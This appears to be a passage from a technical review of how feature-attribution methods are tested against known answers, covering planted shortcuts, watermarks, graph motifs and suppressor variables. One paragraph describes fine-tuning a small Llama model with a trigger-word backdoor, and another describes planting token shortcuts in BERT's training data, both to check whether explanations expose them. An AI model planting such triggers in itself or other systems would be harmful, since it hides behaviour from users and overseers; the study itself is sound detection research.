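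Each comparison used the same base method on both sides, such as Integrated Gradients with and without the graph. The wins are good evidence that following the intermediate steps helps to find the sentences whose removal harms the answer, but they don't show how CAGE compares with other kinds of explanation. The count of wins also doesn't show how large the differences were, and one of the 80 wins was 0.184 against 0.185. Two of the five base methods compute their scores by replacing sentences with end-of-text markers, the same replacement the test uses to measure success. Because CAGE discards negative influences, it can't show that a sentence counted against the answer.

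Walker and Ewetz also ran a test with a known answer. They inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems, so they knew which sentences mattered. They then measured what share of the relevant sentences received a reasonable part of the credit. CAGE won 17 of 20 comparisons on this measure. For the two Llama models, the table shows CAGE's coverage of the relevant sentences (higher is better) and the area under its deletion curve on the same problems (lower is better).

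| Base method in CAGE | Coverage, 3B model | Deletion, 3B model | Coverage, 8B model | Deletion, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.635 | 0.229 | 0.151 | 0.412 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.621 | 0.239 | 0.153 | 0.409 |
| Context length probing | 0.483 | 0.208 | 0.502 | 0.222 |
| ReAGent | 0.437 | 0.204 | 0.472 | 0.218 |
| Sentence replacement | 0.420 | 0.213 | 0.437 | 0.221 |

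The last three methods all perturb the input, and they did better on the deletion test for both models. For the larger model, they also did better when checked against the known answers. But for the smaller model, the two methods that best covered the relevant sentences came last on deletion, so a developer who ran only that test would have rejected them.

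## Which methods succeed when the answer is known in advance?

Walker and Ewetz knew which sentences were irrelevant because they had inserted them. Other researchers have built entire tests around knowing the answer in advance. Some set a model's weights by hand, so they know how every feature affects the output. Some plant a cue in real data and verify that a trained model relies on it. Others generate all the data, which lets them remove part of an input without leaving a gap.

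### Models written by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) test attribution methods on one kind of model behaviour at a time, much as programmers use a small "unit test" to check a single function. For each behaviour, they set the weights of a small neural network so that it computes a chosen formula, and they generate data to go with it. They then report the mean squared error between each method's scores and the true ones. They ran six methods on 1,000 cases per behaviour and repeated the experiment five times.

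Nearly every method had an error of zero when the formula was a weighted sum, so that the true score was $w_i x_i$. The methods began to differ when one feature could cancel another. Lee and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts a patient's risk of death. A normal temperature lowers the predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Suppose a normal temperature takes 2 points off the risk and the drug cancels this. Lee and colleagues get the true scores by adding the temperature first and the drug second.

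| | Temperature | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| True scores | −2 | +2 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | −1 | +1 |

The cancellation pushes the gradients inside the network to zero, so the three methods in the second row give neither feature any credit. The Shapley value averages over both orders, but neither feature changes the output when the drug comes first, so each gets half its true score. Halving an error reduces its square to a quarter, which roughly matches the experiment. The three methods had an error of 0.175, while Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orders of the features, had 0.055.

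In another test, a category changes the weight of a number. Suppose one unit of salary adds 1 point to a young client's credit score and 3 points to an older client's. For an older client with one unit of salary, Lee and colleagues this time add the category first, so the true scores are 3 for salary and 0 for age. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had no error on this test. The exact Shapley values, 2 for salary and 1 for age, count as wrong, and Shapley sampling had an error of 0.073. If the features had been added in the same order as in the temperature test, the true scores would have been 1 for salary and 2 for age, and a score of 3 for salary would have been wrong.

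Kernel SHAP estimates the same quantity as Shapley sampling but did far worse. Its error was 0.470 on the cancellation test, compared with 0.055 for Shapley sampling, and 0.355 on a network that computes whether ten conditions all hold, compared with 0.010. Much of this error probably came from using too few samples, because Kernel SHAP's regression returns the exact Shapley values for any model, linear or not, when it runs on every subset of the features. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the error to the linear model that Kernel SHAP and LIME fit to the network's outputs.

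The test with ten conditions also shows the effect of saturation. If four conditions fail, meeting one of them doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. Gradient times input had an error of 0.094, about what a method would get on random inputs if it scored every condition 0. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had no error.

One test by Lee and colleagues would penalize a method for giving credit to a meaningful zero, such as a heart rate of 0, even though they want methods to do this. They compute a feature's true score by replacing its value with 0, which changes nothing when the value is already 0, so the true score gives that feature no credit.

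The tests can also expose faulty software. For a network whose output does not depend on some of its inputs, DeepLIFT gave those inputs large scores, with an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a bug in Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalising step to the wrong output. When they fixed it, the error fell to zero. A user who had compared DeepLIFT with another method might have mistaken the bug for a theoretical difference between the two.

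Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. On the cancellation test, DeepLIFT's and Integrated Gradients' errors dropped to about 0.06, slightly below Shapley sampling's. They suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. The methods can therefore rank differently on two networks that perform the same task.

### Shortcuts planted in text

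In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues use ordinary models and change the data instead. Other researchers had found that when a film review contains a rating such as "7 / 10", classifiers largely ignore the rest of the text. Bastings and colleagues wanted to know which attribution methods would reveal a shortcut like this to a developer.

They used two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb, and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some of the texts, inserted the artificial tokens "#0" and "#1", and changed the labels to follow one of three rules:

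- Single token: "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: the same, but only if another special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The extra texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules that involve a pair of tokens, Bastings and colleagues also inserted only one of the two tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the token alone did not indicate the label.

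They trained a BiLSTM and BERT, a language model based on attention, on each mixed dataset. To check that the models had learned the rules, they tested each one on new texts that all contained the shortcut. Every model classified at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Models trained on the original data got 50% right, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. On ordinary texts, the models trained on mixed data were at most 0.6 percentage points less accurate on average than those trained on the original data.

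Finally, they ranked the tokens of each text with each attribution method and measured precision, the share of the top one or two tokens that were planted. The table averages their results over the three datasets and three rules, with each method in its best setting.

| Method | BiLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 |
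| LIME | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The gradient is the worst method for the BiLSTM and the best for BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

The settings mattered as much as the method. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a list, which the user has to reduce to one score. Taking the length of the list (the square root of the sum of squares) gives the 0.98. Averaging its entries, which lets positive and negative ones cancel, gives only 0.42. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used averages in 2021 and found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging. For Integrated Gradients on BERT, a baseline of zeros gave the same precision as gradient times input, and a baseline of BERT's mask token did better.

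A method that succeeded on the easiest rule could still do poorly on the others. On the BiLSTM, gradient times input found all the single-token shortcuts but only 35% of the planted tokens when the IMDb rule depended on context. The gradient's precision for the BiLSTM was about 0.5 on most of the two-token rules. On the Wikipedia comments with the context rule, a user would have had to read down the ranking to about the 26th token, on average, to find both planted tokens.

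Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The planted tokens were also new to the vocabulary and had no other meaning. A shortcut that uses an ordinary word such as "not" might be harder to find.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of the language model Llama 3.2 to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contains the word "Bumfuzzle". They trained two models this way, and both responded to the trigger every time. One kept its general abilities and solved about half of a set of maths problems, while the other, trained more aggressively, solved only 8%.

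On the aggressively trained version, occlusion assigned all of the attribution to the trigger and scored 1.00. Shapley sampling scored 0.67, LIME 0.37, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and Integrated Gradients 0.04. Lee and colleagues think Integrated Gradients did badly because its straight-line path passes through points between tokens that correspond to no text. On the version that had kept its abilities, the methods ranked in the same order, but none scored above 0.08. That version responded to the trigger just as reliably, so the low scores are a reason to be cautious about attributions for language models in ordinary use.

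### Cues planted in photographs

A model may not need a cue that researchers plant in its training data. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) tested methods on models whose relative reliance on different features was supposed to be known, and found that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a model to tell dogs from birds in pictures whose backgrounds matched the label perfectly. The model did well on the backgrounds alone, so they concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background.

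In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same data and found that it also did well on the animals alone, so an explanation that highlighted the dog might have been right. They raise a similar objection to Yang's test, where a model that classifies backgrounds may not need a foreground object, even if the object also predicts the label.

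They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and paired species that are easy to confuse, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. They then gave every photograph a new label at random, so that the bird could not be used to predict the label, and altered all the photographs with the positive label in one of five ways: a watermark, a blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. A network could then do better than chance only by detecting the alteration.

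They trained 100 networks and kept those with an accuracy above 95%. A network that ignored the alteration would have a chance of less than one in $10^{40}$ of doing this well on 200 test photographs. For each explanation, Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell in the altered region $F$:

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}$$

This share should be close to 1. For photographs without the alteration, $F$ is the region where it would have been, because the network can use its absence as evidence.

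SHAP did better than the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME, but it put only 69% of the attribution in the right region. The regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have scored 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Hiding patches of an image can show the effect of removing a watermark, but it can't add one to a photograph that has none. The explanations for negative predictions were therefore especially misleading.

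In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the bird partly predictive of the label by letting each photograph keep its original label with probability $r$. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and a network makes no mistakes. Its accuracy would be 50% with no information, at most 80% with only the bird, and 100% with only the alteration. Dividing the 50-point gain according to the Shapley value gives the alteration at least 35 points and the bird at most 15, so the alteration should receive at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as they should. For the other alterations, even SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values, showed no such trend.

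Zhou and colleagues also tested attention on 12,000 beer reviews. They gave each review a random label and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The networks classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, so they must have used the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention on average over 11 training runs. In one variant, only the articles in the second half of each review depended on the label. These received 12.0% of the attention, while the uninformative articles in the first half received 12.6%. The networks were BiLSTMs, so a hidden state at another word could have carried information about an article, which is the problem Jain and Wallace had suspected.

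Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better. Nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly in the simple version of the test. But in the variants with uninformative articles, they sometimes selected those too, which would suggest to a reader that these articles had influenced the prediction.

### Cues that the user doesn't suspect

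As Zhou and colleagues point out, a developer who suspects that a network uses a watermark can compare its predictions for the same photographs with and without the watermark. She doesn't need an attribution method for this. Attributions are most useful for cues she hasn't thought of, but finding those is harder, because the explanation has to highlight the cue and she has to recognise it as one.

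Zhou and colleagues tested part of this by varying the visibility of the alterations, for example by changing the size of a watermark's letters. SHAP gave large watermarks more credit than small ones, although the networks relied on both. It therefore worked best on the watermarks a developer would be most likely to notice without it. The researchers found no consistent trend for the other methods and alterations.

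A developer can fail to recognise a spurious cue even if the explanation is right. Suppose a network relies on a slight change of hue over a bird's body. A correct heat map would highlight the body, as it would for a network that had learned to recognise the species. A developer who suspects the hue can test it, but one who doesn't would probably be reassured by the map. Adebayo and colleagues returned to this problem in their 2022 paper, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*.

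A method that scores well on a planted watermark can be less useful in practice than its score suggests, because the experimenter knows where the watermark is and measures the attribution there, but a developer sees only a heat map and has to guess what it means.

### Generated birds, curves and tables

If experimenters generate the whole input, they can remove an object and show what was behind it. CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark for visual explanations, supplies the locations of the relevant features. FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes further and measures how much each feature matters to the model. Its cartoon birds have parts such as a beak, wings, feet and a tail, each in several versions, and the combination determines which of 50 classes a bird belongs to. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings isn't an unfamiliar input.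 The true importance of part $S_j$ is the change in the model's output when it disappears:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S_j})$$

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend this design to other kinds of data. They first turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes and dropped three classes that had differed from others only in colour, leaving 47. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 to recognise these classes, then removed one part at a time and measured the change in the model's output. Each pixel in a part received that change as its true score. They then compared these scores with the explanations from six methods.

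The ranking depended on the measure. One measure, similarity, adds up the overlap between the true scores $g$ and the method's scores $e$:

$$\text{SIM} = \sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$$

If both lists sum to 1, a perfect explanation has a SIM of 1. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scored highest, at 0.38, and LIME scored lowest, at 0.29. Another measure is how well a method separates relevant pixels from randomly drawn ones, where random maps score 0.5. LIME scored highest on this measure, at 0.93, while the gradient scored 0.50 and Integrated Gradients 0.51. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME divides the image into segments before scoring it, which separates the bird from the background. It then divides the credit poorly among the parts of the bird.

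Miró-Nicolau and colleagues made time series by tracing the outline of each bird's silhouette and recording the distance from its centre to each point, up to 1,251 points per bird. Removing the wings from the picture changes the part of the series that came from the wings. RISE, which hides random stretches of the input and averages the results, had the highest similarity to the true scores, 0.52, followed by LIME with 0.44. Kernel SHAP scored 0.007. It treated each point as a separate feature, and they suggest that this ignored how strongly neighbouring points depend on one another. The classifier's moderate accuracy (an F1 score of 0.63) doesn't invalidate the comparison, because the true scores come from the classifier's own outputs.

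For tabular data, the gradient had a nearly perfect similarity of 0.98 to the true scores, and LIME came last with 0.56. But the definition of the true scores made the gradient's success almost inevitable. The model had three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and a feature's true score was the change in output when its value dropped by one step. That change is approximately 0.01 times the gradient for that feature.

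For the bank's applicant with three years in her job, this test would give the job a true score of 0, so the gradient would be right. XAI-Units usually sets a feature to 0 instead. That would give the job a true score of 1, so Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) would be right and the gradient wrong. Both tests describe the model correctly, but they rank the two methods in opposite orders.

Researchers who study time series can also plant patterns in the data. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents software that adds a pattern, such as a pulse or a burst of oscillation, to background noise and records where it is. Baer doesn't rank any methods but warns that the generated data can contain other cues to the class. For example, if a program rescales every series to the same variance, the noise shrinks more in the class with the larger pattern. A classifier could then use the noise outside the marked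 stretch, and an explanation that correctly highlighted that noise would get a low score.

### Researchers who test their own methods

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) study class activation maps, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM. They placed circles, squares and triangles on busy pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have based their predictions on the shapes. The researchers explained the predictions with ten methods, but they used the known answers to evaluate removal tests and similar measures rather than to rank the methods.

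A measure called ARCC correlated best with the known answers. It combines ROAD, the removal test by Rong and colleagues, with two other terms, one rewarding maps that highlight only a small area. On FunnyBirds, ROAD alone did about as well. This is some evidence for ROAD, despite its reported bias towards blurry maps.

Domeniconi and colleagues then used ARCC to promote their own method, RefineCAM, on ordinary photographs. RefineCAM multiplies the maps from several layers of a network, so a pixel keeps a high score only if it scores highly in every layer. It raised the ARCC score in 13 of 20 comparisons, but it lowered the score of four of the five methods it was applied to on Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer and one of the four networks tested. Multiplying maps tends to shrink the highlighted area, which ARCC rewards directly. They had the data to measure how close RefineCAM's maps came to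 the planted shapes, but they don't report the result.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compares a new method for tabular data with four established ones against known answers. He generated data with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the class, and trained a network on each of three tasks. The method starts from gradient times input but first multiplies the gradient $g$ by a matrix $M$:

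$$\phi_j = (x_j - x'_j)\,(gM)_j, \qquad M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\, g_i^{\top}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for the $i$-th training case and $x'$ is the average input. Katakam drops the weakest directions from $M$, so the method favours features that the network is sensitive to across the whole training set. Its scores had the highest rank correlation with the true scores on all three tasks, though only narrowly on two. It also assigned the least importance to irrelevant features and was at least 350 times as fast as SHAP.

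The test favors the method because the true scores for the two non-linear tasks are gradient times input, computed on the formula that generated the data. If a class score is $x_0 x_1 + x_2$ and all three features are 1, each feature has a true score of 1 before rescaling. The Shapley values with a baseline of zero are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so an exact Shapley calculation would be marked as partly wrong. Despite this disadvantage, SHAP beat ordinary gradient times input.

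The other problem is that the true scores come from the formula, not the network. On the non-linear tasks, the networks fitted all their training labels, including those changed by random noise, but classified only about 85% of new cases correctly, so they had memorised more than the formula. If they used irrelevant features to do so, an explanation that gave those features some credit would be faithful to the network but score worse. In a ROAR test on two real datasets, which lacked known answers, the new method came last on one and third on the other, although all five methods were very close.

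### Does any ranking hold across the tests?

The table collects the main results. The scales differ between rows, so scores are comparable only within a row. The figures for the cancellation and interaction tests are errors, so lower is better.

| Test | Model and data | Planted answer | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, cancellation | Handwritten network, table | One feature cancels another | Shapley sampling, 0.055 | Kernel SHAP, 0.470 |
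| Lee and colleagues, interaction | Handwritten network, table | A category changes a weight | Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, 0.000 | Kernel SHAP, 0.128 |
| Lee and colleagues, trigger | Aggressively trained Llama 3.2, prompts | One rare word | Occlusion, 1.00 | Integrated Gradients, 0.04 |
| Bastings and colleagues | BiLSTM, reviews and comments | One or two tokens | Integrated Gradients, 0.88 | Gradient, 0.61 |
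| Bastings and colleagues | BERT, reviews and comments | One or two tokens | Gradient, 0.98 | Gradient times input, 0.44 |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-34, bird photographs | Watermark or other alteration | SHAP, 69% | No single figure |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, similarity | ResNet-50, silhouettes | Parts of a bird | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, 0.38 | LIME, 0.29 |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, similarity | MultiRocket with a linear classifier, curves | Parts of a bird | RISE, 0.52 | Kernel SHAP, 0.007 |
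| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, similarity | Small network, table | Change after one small step | Gradient, 0.98 | LIME, 0.56 |
| Katakam, linear | Small network, table | Five of 20 features | Katakam's own, 0.71; LIME, 0.70 | Gradient times input, 0.52 |
| Katakam, interaction | Small network, table | Six of 20 features | Katakam's own, 0.53; SHAP, 0.47 | LIME, 0.23 |

No method is best in every row, and several rank first in one row and last in another. Integrated Gradients ranks first on the BiLSTM and last on the trigger word. The gradient ranks last on the BiLSTM but first on BERT, even though the data and the planted tokens are the same.

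LIME's results depend on how non-linear the model is. In Katakam's linear task, it almost matched the new method and was the best at naming the five relevant features. When features interacted, it came last, as one would expect of a method that fits a linear model. But LIME was the steadiest method in Bastings and colleagues' experiment, with scores of 0.85 and 0.83. Each rule in that experiment involved only one or two tokens, so a few large coefficients could represent it fairly well.

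Results for "SHAP" depend on which program a study used. Shapley sampling was never the worst method in any of Lee and colleagues' tests with known scores, and it came second on the trigger word, though it took about ten times as long as the other methods. Kernel SHAP was often last. On the silhouettes, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues gave it only 25 samples per explanation, compared with 1,500 for LIME. A poor result from so few samples is weak evidence about Shapley values, but it matters to users who keep similar settings.

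Some differences come from the model rather than the method. Lee and colleagues also planted shapes on textured backgrounds unrelated to the class. Gradient times input put 96% of the attribution on or close to the shape with a convolutional network, but only 71% with a vision transformer, which processes an image as patches linked by attention. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT dropped by similar amounts. The transformer classified only 82% of the images correctly, so it may actually have used the background. Without a check like the one Bastings and colleagues ran, it is unclear whether the drop comes from the methods or the network.

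The tests provide the least evidence about correlated features, because none of them varies the correlation and records how the ranking changes. The tests on curves come closest, since neighbouring points on a curve have similar values. In those tests, methods that hid whole stretches did better than Kernel SHAP, which scored single points. In tabular data, correlation also affects what counts as correct, as it did for Chen and colleagues' planted genes.

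A developer therefore can't just adopt the method that did best in a published test. Zhou and colleagues recommend that she first train a model of the same kind on data with a planted cue and check whether her chosen method finds the cue. For photographs, she would need to repeat this with several kinds of cue, since a method that finds a watermark can still miss a change of hue.

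## Should ground truth describe the model, the data or human judgement?

Researchers who test attribution methods against known answers get those answers from different sources. Katakam computed his from the formula that generated the data, while Miró-Nicolau and colleagues removed parts of a pictured bird and measured how the network's output changed. Others use words or image regions that people have marked as relevant. An explanation can therefore be judged against what is informative about the target (the quantity the model is meant to predict), what the model uses, or what people would mark.

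An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier used snow to tell wolves from huskies, because the wolves in its training photographs were in snow. A heat map that highlights the snow is therefore right about both the classifier and its training data. But snow doesn't identify wolves in general, and people asked to mark the wolf wouldn't mark the snow. A heat map that highlights the muzzle would fit those people's judgement and be right about wolves in general, but it would misdescribe the classifier.

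Miró-Nicolau and colleagues want explanations to describe the model even if it relies on spurious correlations. Jacovi and Goldberg call this faithfulness. Many users, however, read explanations to learn about patients, applicants or genes, so it matters to them whether a correct description of the model also describes the data.

### Equally good models with different explanations

If the data alone determined the right attribution, accurate models of the same data should have similar explanations. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tested this on 24 tabular datasets by applying one method, SHAP, to several models, whereas Krishna and colleagues had applied several methods to one model. Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each dataset, kept the test cases that all five put in the same class (68% on average), and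 correlated the models' SHAP rankings for each case.

Explanations of two tree-based models had an average rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In census data on income, for example, XGBoost, one of the tree-based models, made the same predictions as the logistic regression for 200 people. XGBoost's top features were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find sex near the top of the logistic regression's explanation but not XGBoost's. Both explanations may be correct, because the models are different functions that assign each of these people to the same class.

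Part of the difference comes from interactions. A linear model's SHAP scores can't reflect them, so ten years of experience get the same score for a graduate and a school leaver. A tree-based model can learn that experience pays more for graduates, and its scores will then reflect that. Thackshanaramana argues that more data wouldn't close such a gap, because a linear model can't represent the interaction.

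A further experiment added neural networks. The last column gives the share of comparisons with a correlation below 0.5.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with linear | 0.83 | 7% |
| Tree with tree | 0.72 | 10% |
| Neural with neural | 0.55 | 34% |
| Linear with tree | 0.53 | 40% |
| Neural with tree | 0.51 | 49% |
| Neural with linear | 0.51 | 47% |

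Explanations of different neural networks agreed with one another barely more than with explanations of other kinds of model. Thackshanaramana suspects this is because training from different random starting values leads the networks to different solutions, and calls the result a limitation of the account. So the title's claim that the class of model determines the explanation fits trees and linear models much better than it fits neural networks.

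There are other reasons for caution. The gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 with LIME on five datasets. Some of the gap may also come from software, because the study used an exact algorithm for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana's central result is a correlation of 1.000 between XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so the different seeds probably produced the same model.

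Even so, knowing the data isn't enough to know the right attribution for a model. Thackshanaramana proposes that users average the correlations between the explanations of several models and distrust an explanation when the average is below 0.5. In a check on the same datasets, explanations that scored above 0.7 agreed with those of a model left out of the average 89% of the time, compared with 34% for scores below 0.5. A low score is a good reason not to treat the explanation as a fact about the applicant, but it isn't evidence that the explanation misdescribes the bank's model that rejected her.

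### Networks that ignore the planted answer

The same problem affects tests in which the experimenter plants the answer. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) pointed this out for graph neural networks in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. The input to these networks is a graph, which is a set of nodes and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In many benchmarks, researchers attach a small pattern of nodes, called a motif, to a larger graph. The motif determines the label, so the benchmark treats it as the correct explanation.

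*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* summarises several ways in which this goes wrong. One involves the bias term, a constant that a network adds to its output. Suppose every graph contains either motif A or motif B. A network can give class A a score of

$$f_A = 1 - 2 \cdot [\text{B is present}]$$

and predict A whenever the score is positive. It classifies every graph correctly without ever detecting motif A. For a graph that contains A, an explanation that highlights A gets full marks from the benchmark, but deleting A from the graph would change nothing.

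Accuracy checks like those of Bastings and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues can't detect the problem here, because the network's accuracy is perfect. An experimenter would have to remove motif A and see whether the score changes.

A method can also do well for reasons unrelated to the network. If the motif is always next to the node whose label the network predicts, a program that returns the nearest neighbours will find it. A correct explanation will score badly if the network is poorly trained or its architecture forces it to process nodes outside the motif.

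Faber and colleagues kept planted answers but designed three synthetic benchmarks to avoid these problems. They used the benchmarks to test gradient-based methods and two methods made for graphs. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) accepts their criticism and presents a program that generates graphs designed to avoid the same problems. On these graphs, leading methods failed when the correct explanation had many nodes and links.

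### A useful feature that is not informative

In the graph example, the network fails to use an informative feature. The reverse also happens. Suppose a hospital weighs patients in their wheelchairs and also weighs each empty wheelchair. Let $y$ be the patient's weight and $n$ the wheelchair's, both measured as differences from the average. Then

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

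The model $f$ is perfect. But if wheelchairs are assigned without regard to weight, the chair's weight alone gives no information about the patient. It is a suppressor variable, which helps the model only by cancelling noise in $x_1$.

Suppose a patient is 10 kg heavier than average and uses a wheelchair 5 kg heavier than average. In units of 10 kg, $y = 1$ and $n = 0.5$, so $x_1 = 1.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. Gradient times input gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values give the same scores if the baseline is the average. Conditional Shapley values, which are meant to be true to the data, give the chair a positive score. If $y$ and $n$ are normally distributed with equal variance, the best estimate of $y$ from $x_1$ alone is 0.75, and adding $x_2$ raises it to 1. The chair gets half of that increase, 0.125, and the combined weight gets 0.875.

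Haufe and colleagues pointed out this effect in 2014. In 2022, Wilming and colleagues proposed ruling it out by counting a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. All the methods in the example violate this condition. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, including Wilming and Haufe, argue that this violation makes attribution unfit for several of its stated purposes.

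A developer looking for faults in a model might take a large score for the wheelchair as a sign of a spurious cue and remove it, which would make the model worse. A researcher who looks for biological markers of a disease among the highest-scoring features will pick up suppressors that have nothing to do with the disease. Someone who wants a different outcome might be advised to change a suppressor, which can change the prediction without changing the outcome itself. Clark and colleagues add an example from the courts, in which a model might include race or sex only to remove its influence on the other features. They think such a use may be desirable, but the attribution would look like evidence of discrimination.

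They also object to removal tests. If an experimenter replaces the chair's weight with the average, the model's output goes from 1 to 1.5, so methods that give the chair a high score do well on a deletion test. They cite Wilming and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that such tests encourage attribution to suppressors in general.

One reply is that the model does use $x_2$. If the chair's scale read 10 kg too high, the predicted weight would be 10 kg too low. An explanation that scored the chair 0 might lead an engineer to disconnect that scale, and every prediction would then be off by the difference between the chair's weight and the average chair weight. The score of −0.5 is correct by the standard of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. Clark and colleagues agree that the best model must use suppressors, but they dispute what users may conclude from the score.

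The reply works for someone who wants to know which inputs must be reliable, or how to change the model's output, because that person needs the score for the chair. But someone who wants to know which measurements are related to a disease needs an explanation that leaves out suppressors, which none of the standard methods guarantees.

The condition causes a problem when applied to single features. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when one of two switches is up and the other is down, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The switches together determine whether the lamp is on, but neither alone is associated with it, so under the condition neither could count as important. The wheelchair is a milder case of this problem, because its weight is informative to anyone who also knows the combined weight.

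Researchers can avoid choosing between the standards by reporting both. Clark and colleagues describe an approach from 2015 that combines a model of all the features with a separate statistical test of each one:

| | Associated with the target by itself | Not associated by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses it | Informative feature | Suppressor |
| Model doesn't use it | Informative but unused | Irrelevant |

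For linear models, Haufe and colleagues had already proposed replacing each of the model's weights with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. In the wheelchair example, this gives 1 for the combined weight and 0 for the chair. These numbers describe the data, and a user who wants to know what the model does still needs the model's weights, 1 and −1. The test of single features would also put a two-switch case in the wrong cell of the table, so it is a useful addition but not a full account of what is informative.

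### Does the score depend on what the network learned?

The suppressor argument assumes that attributions at least reflect what a model has learned. Clark and colleagues tested this assumption, starting from a well-known success of attribution. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier of horses and cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that occurred mostly in one class. Researchers have since cited this result as proof that attribution exposes spurious cues. But a watermark also has bright letters and sharp edges, so the map might have highlighted it even if the classifier did not rely on it.

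To find out, Clark and colleagues made three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped to distinguish dogs from cats. In the balanced version, half of each had the watermark, which made it useless for telling them apart. The last version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version. The table shows the networks' accuracy, measured as the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph.

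| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the confounded networks relied on the watermark, because they did much worse when it no longer indicated the class. A useful explanation should therefore assign the watermark more importance for these networks than for the balanced ones.

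The researchers explained each test photograph twice, with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (the method Neely and colleagues call Grad-SHAP), two versions of LRP, and deconvolution (DeconvNet). They then divided the average score in the watermark's area $W$ by the average score in the whole image:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} |\phi_i|}{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\phi_i|}$$

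This ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever photographs the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. The ratio was highest for networks that had never seen a watermark before the test. An edge detector, which uses no network, gave a similar pattern.

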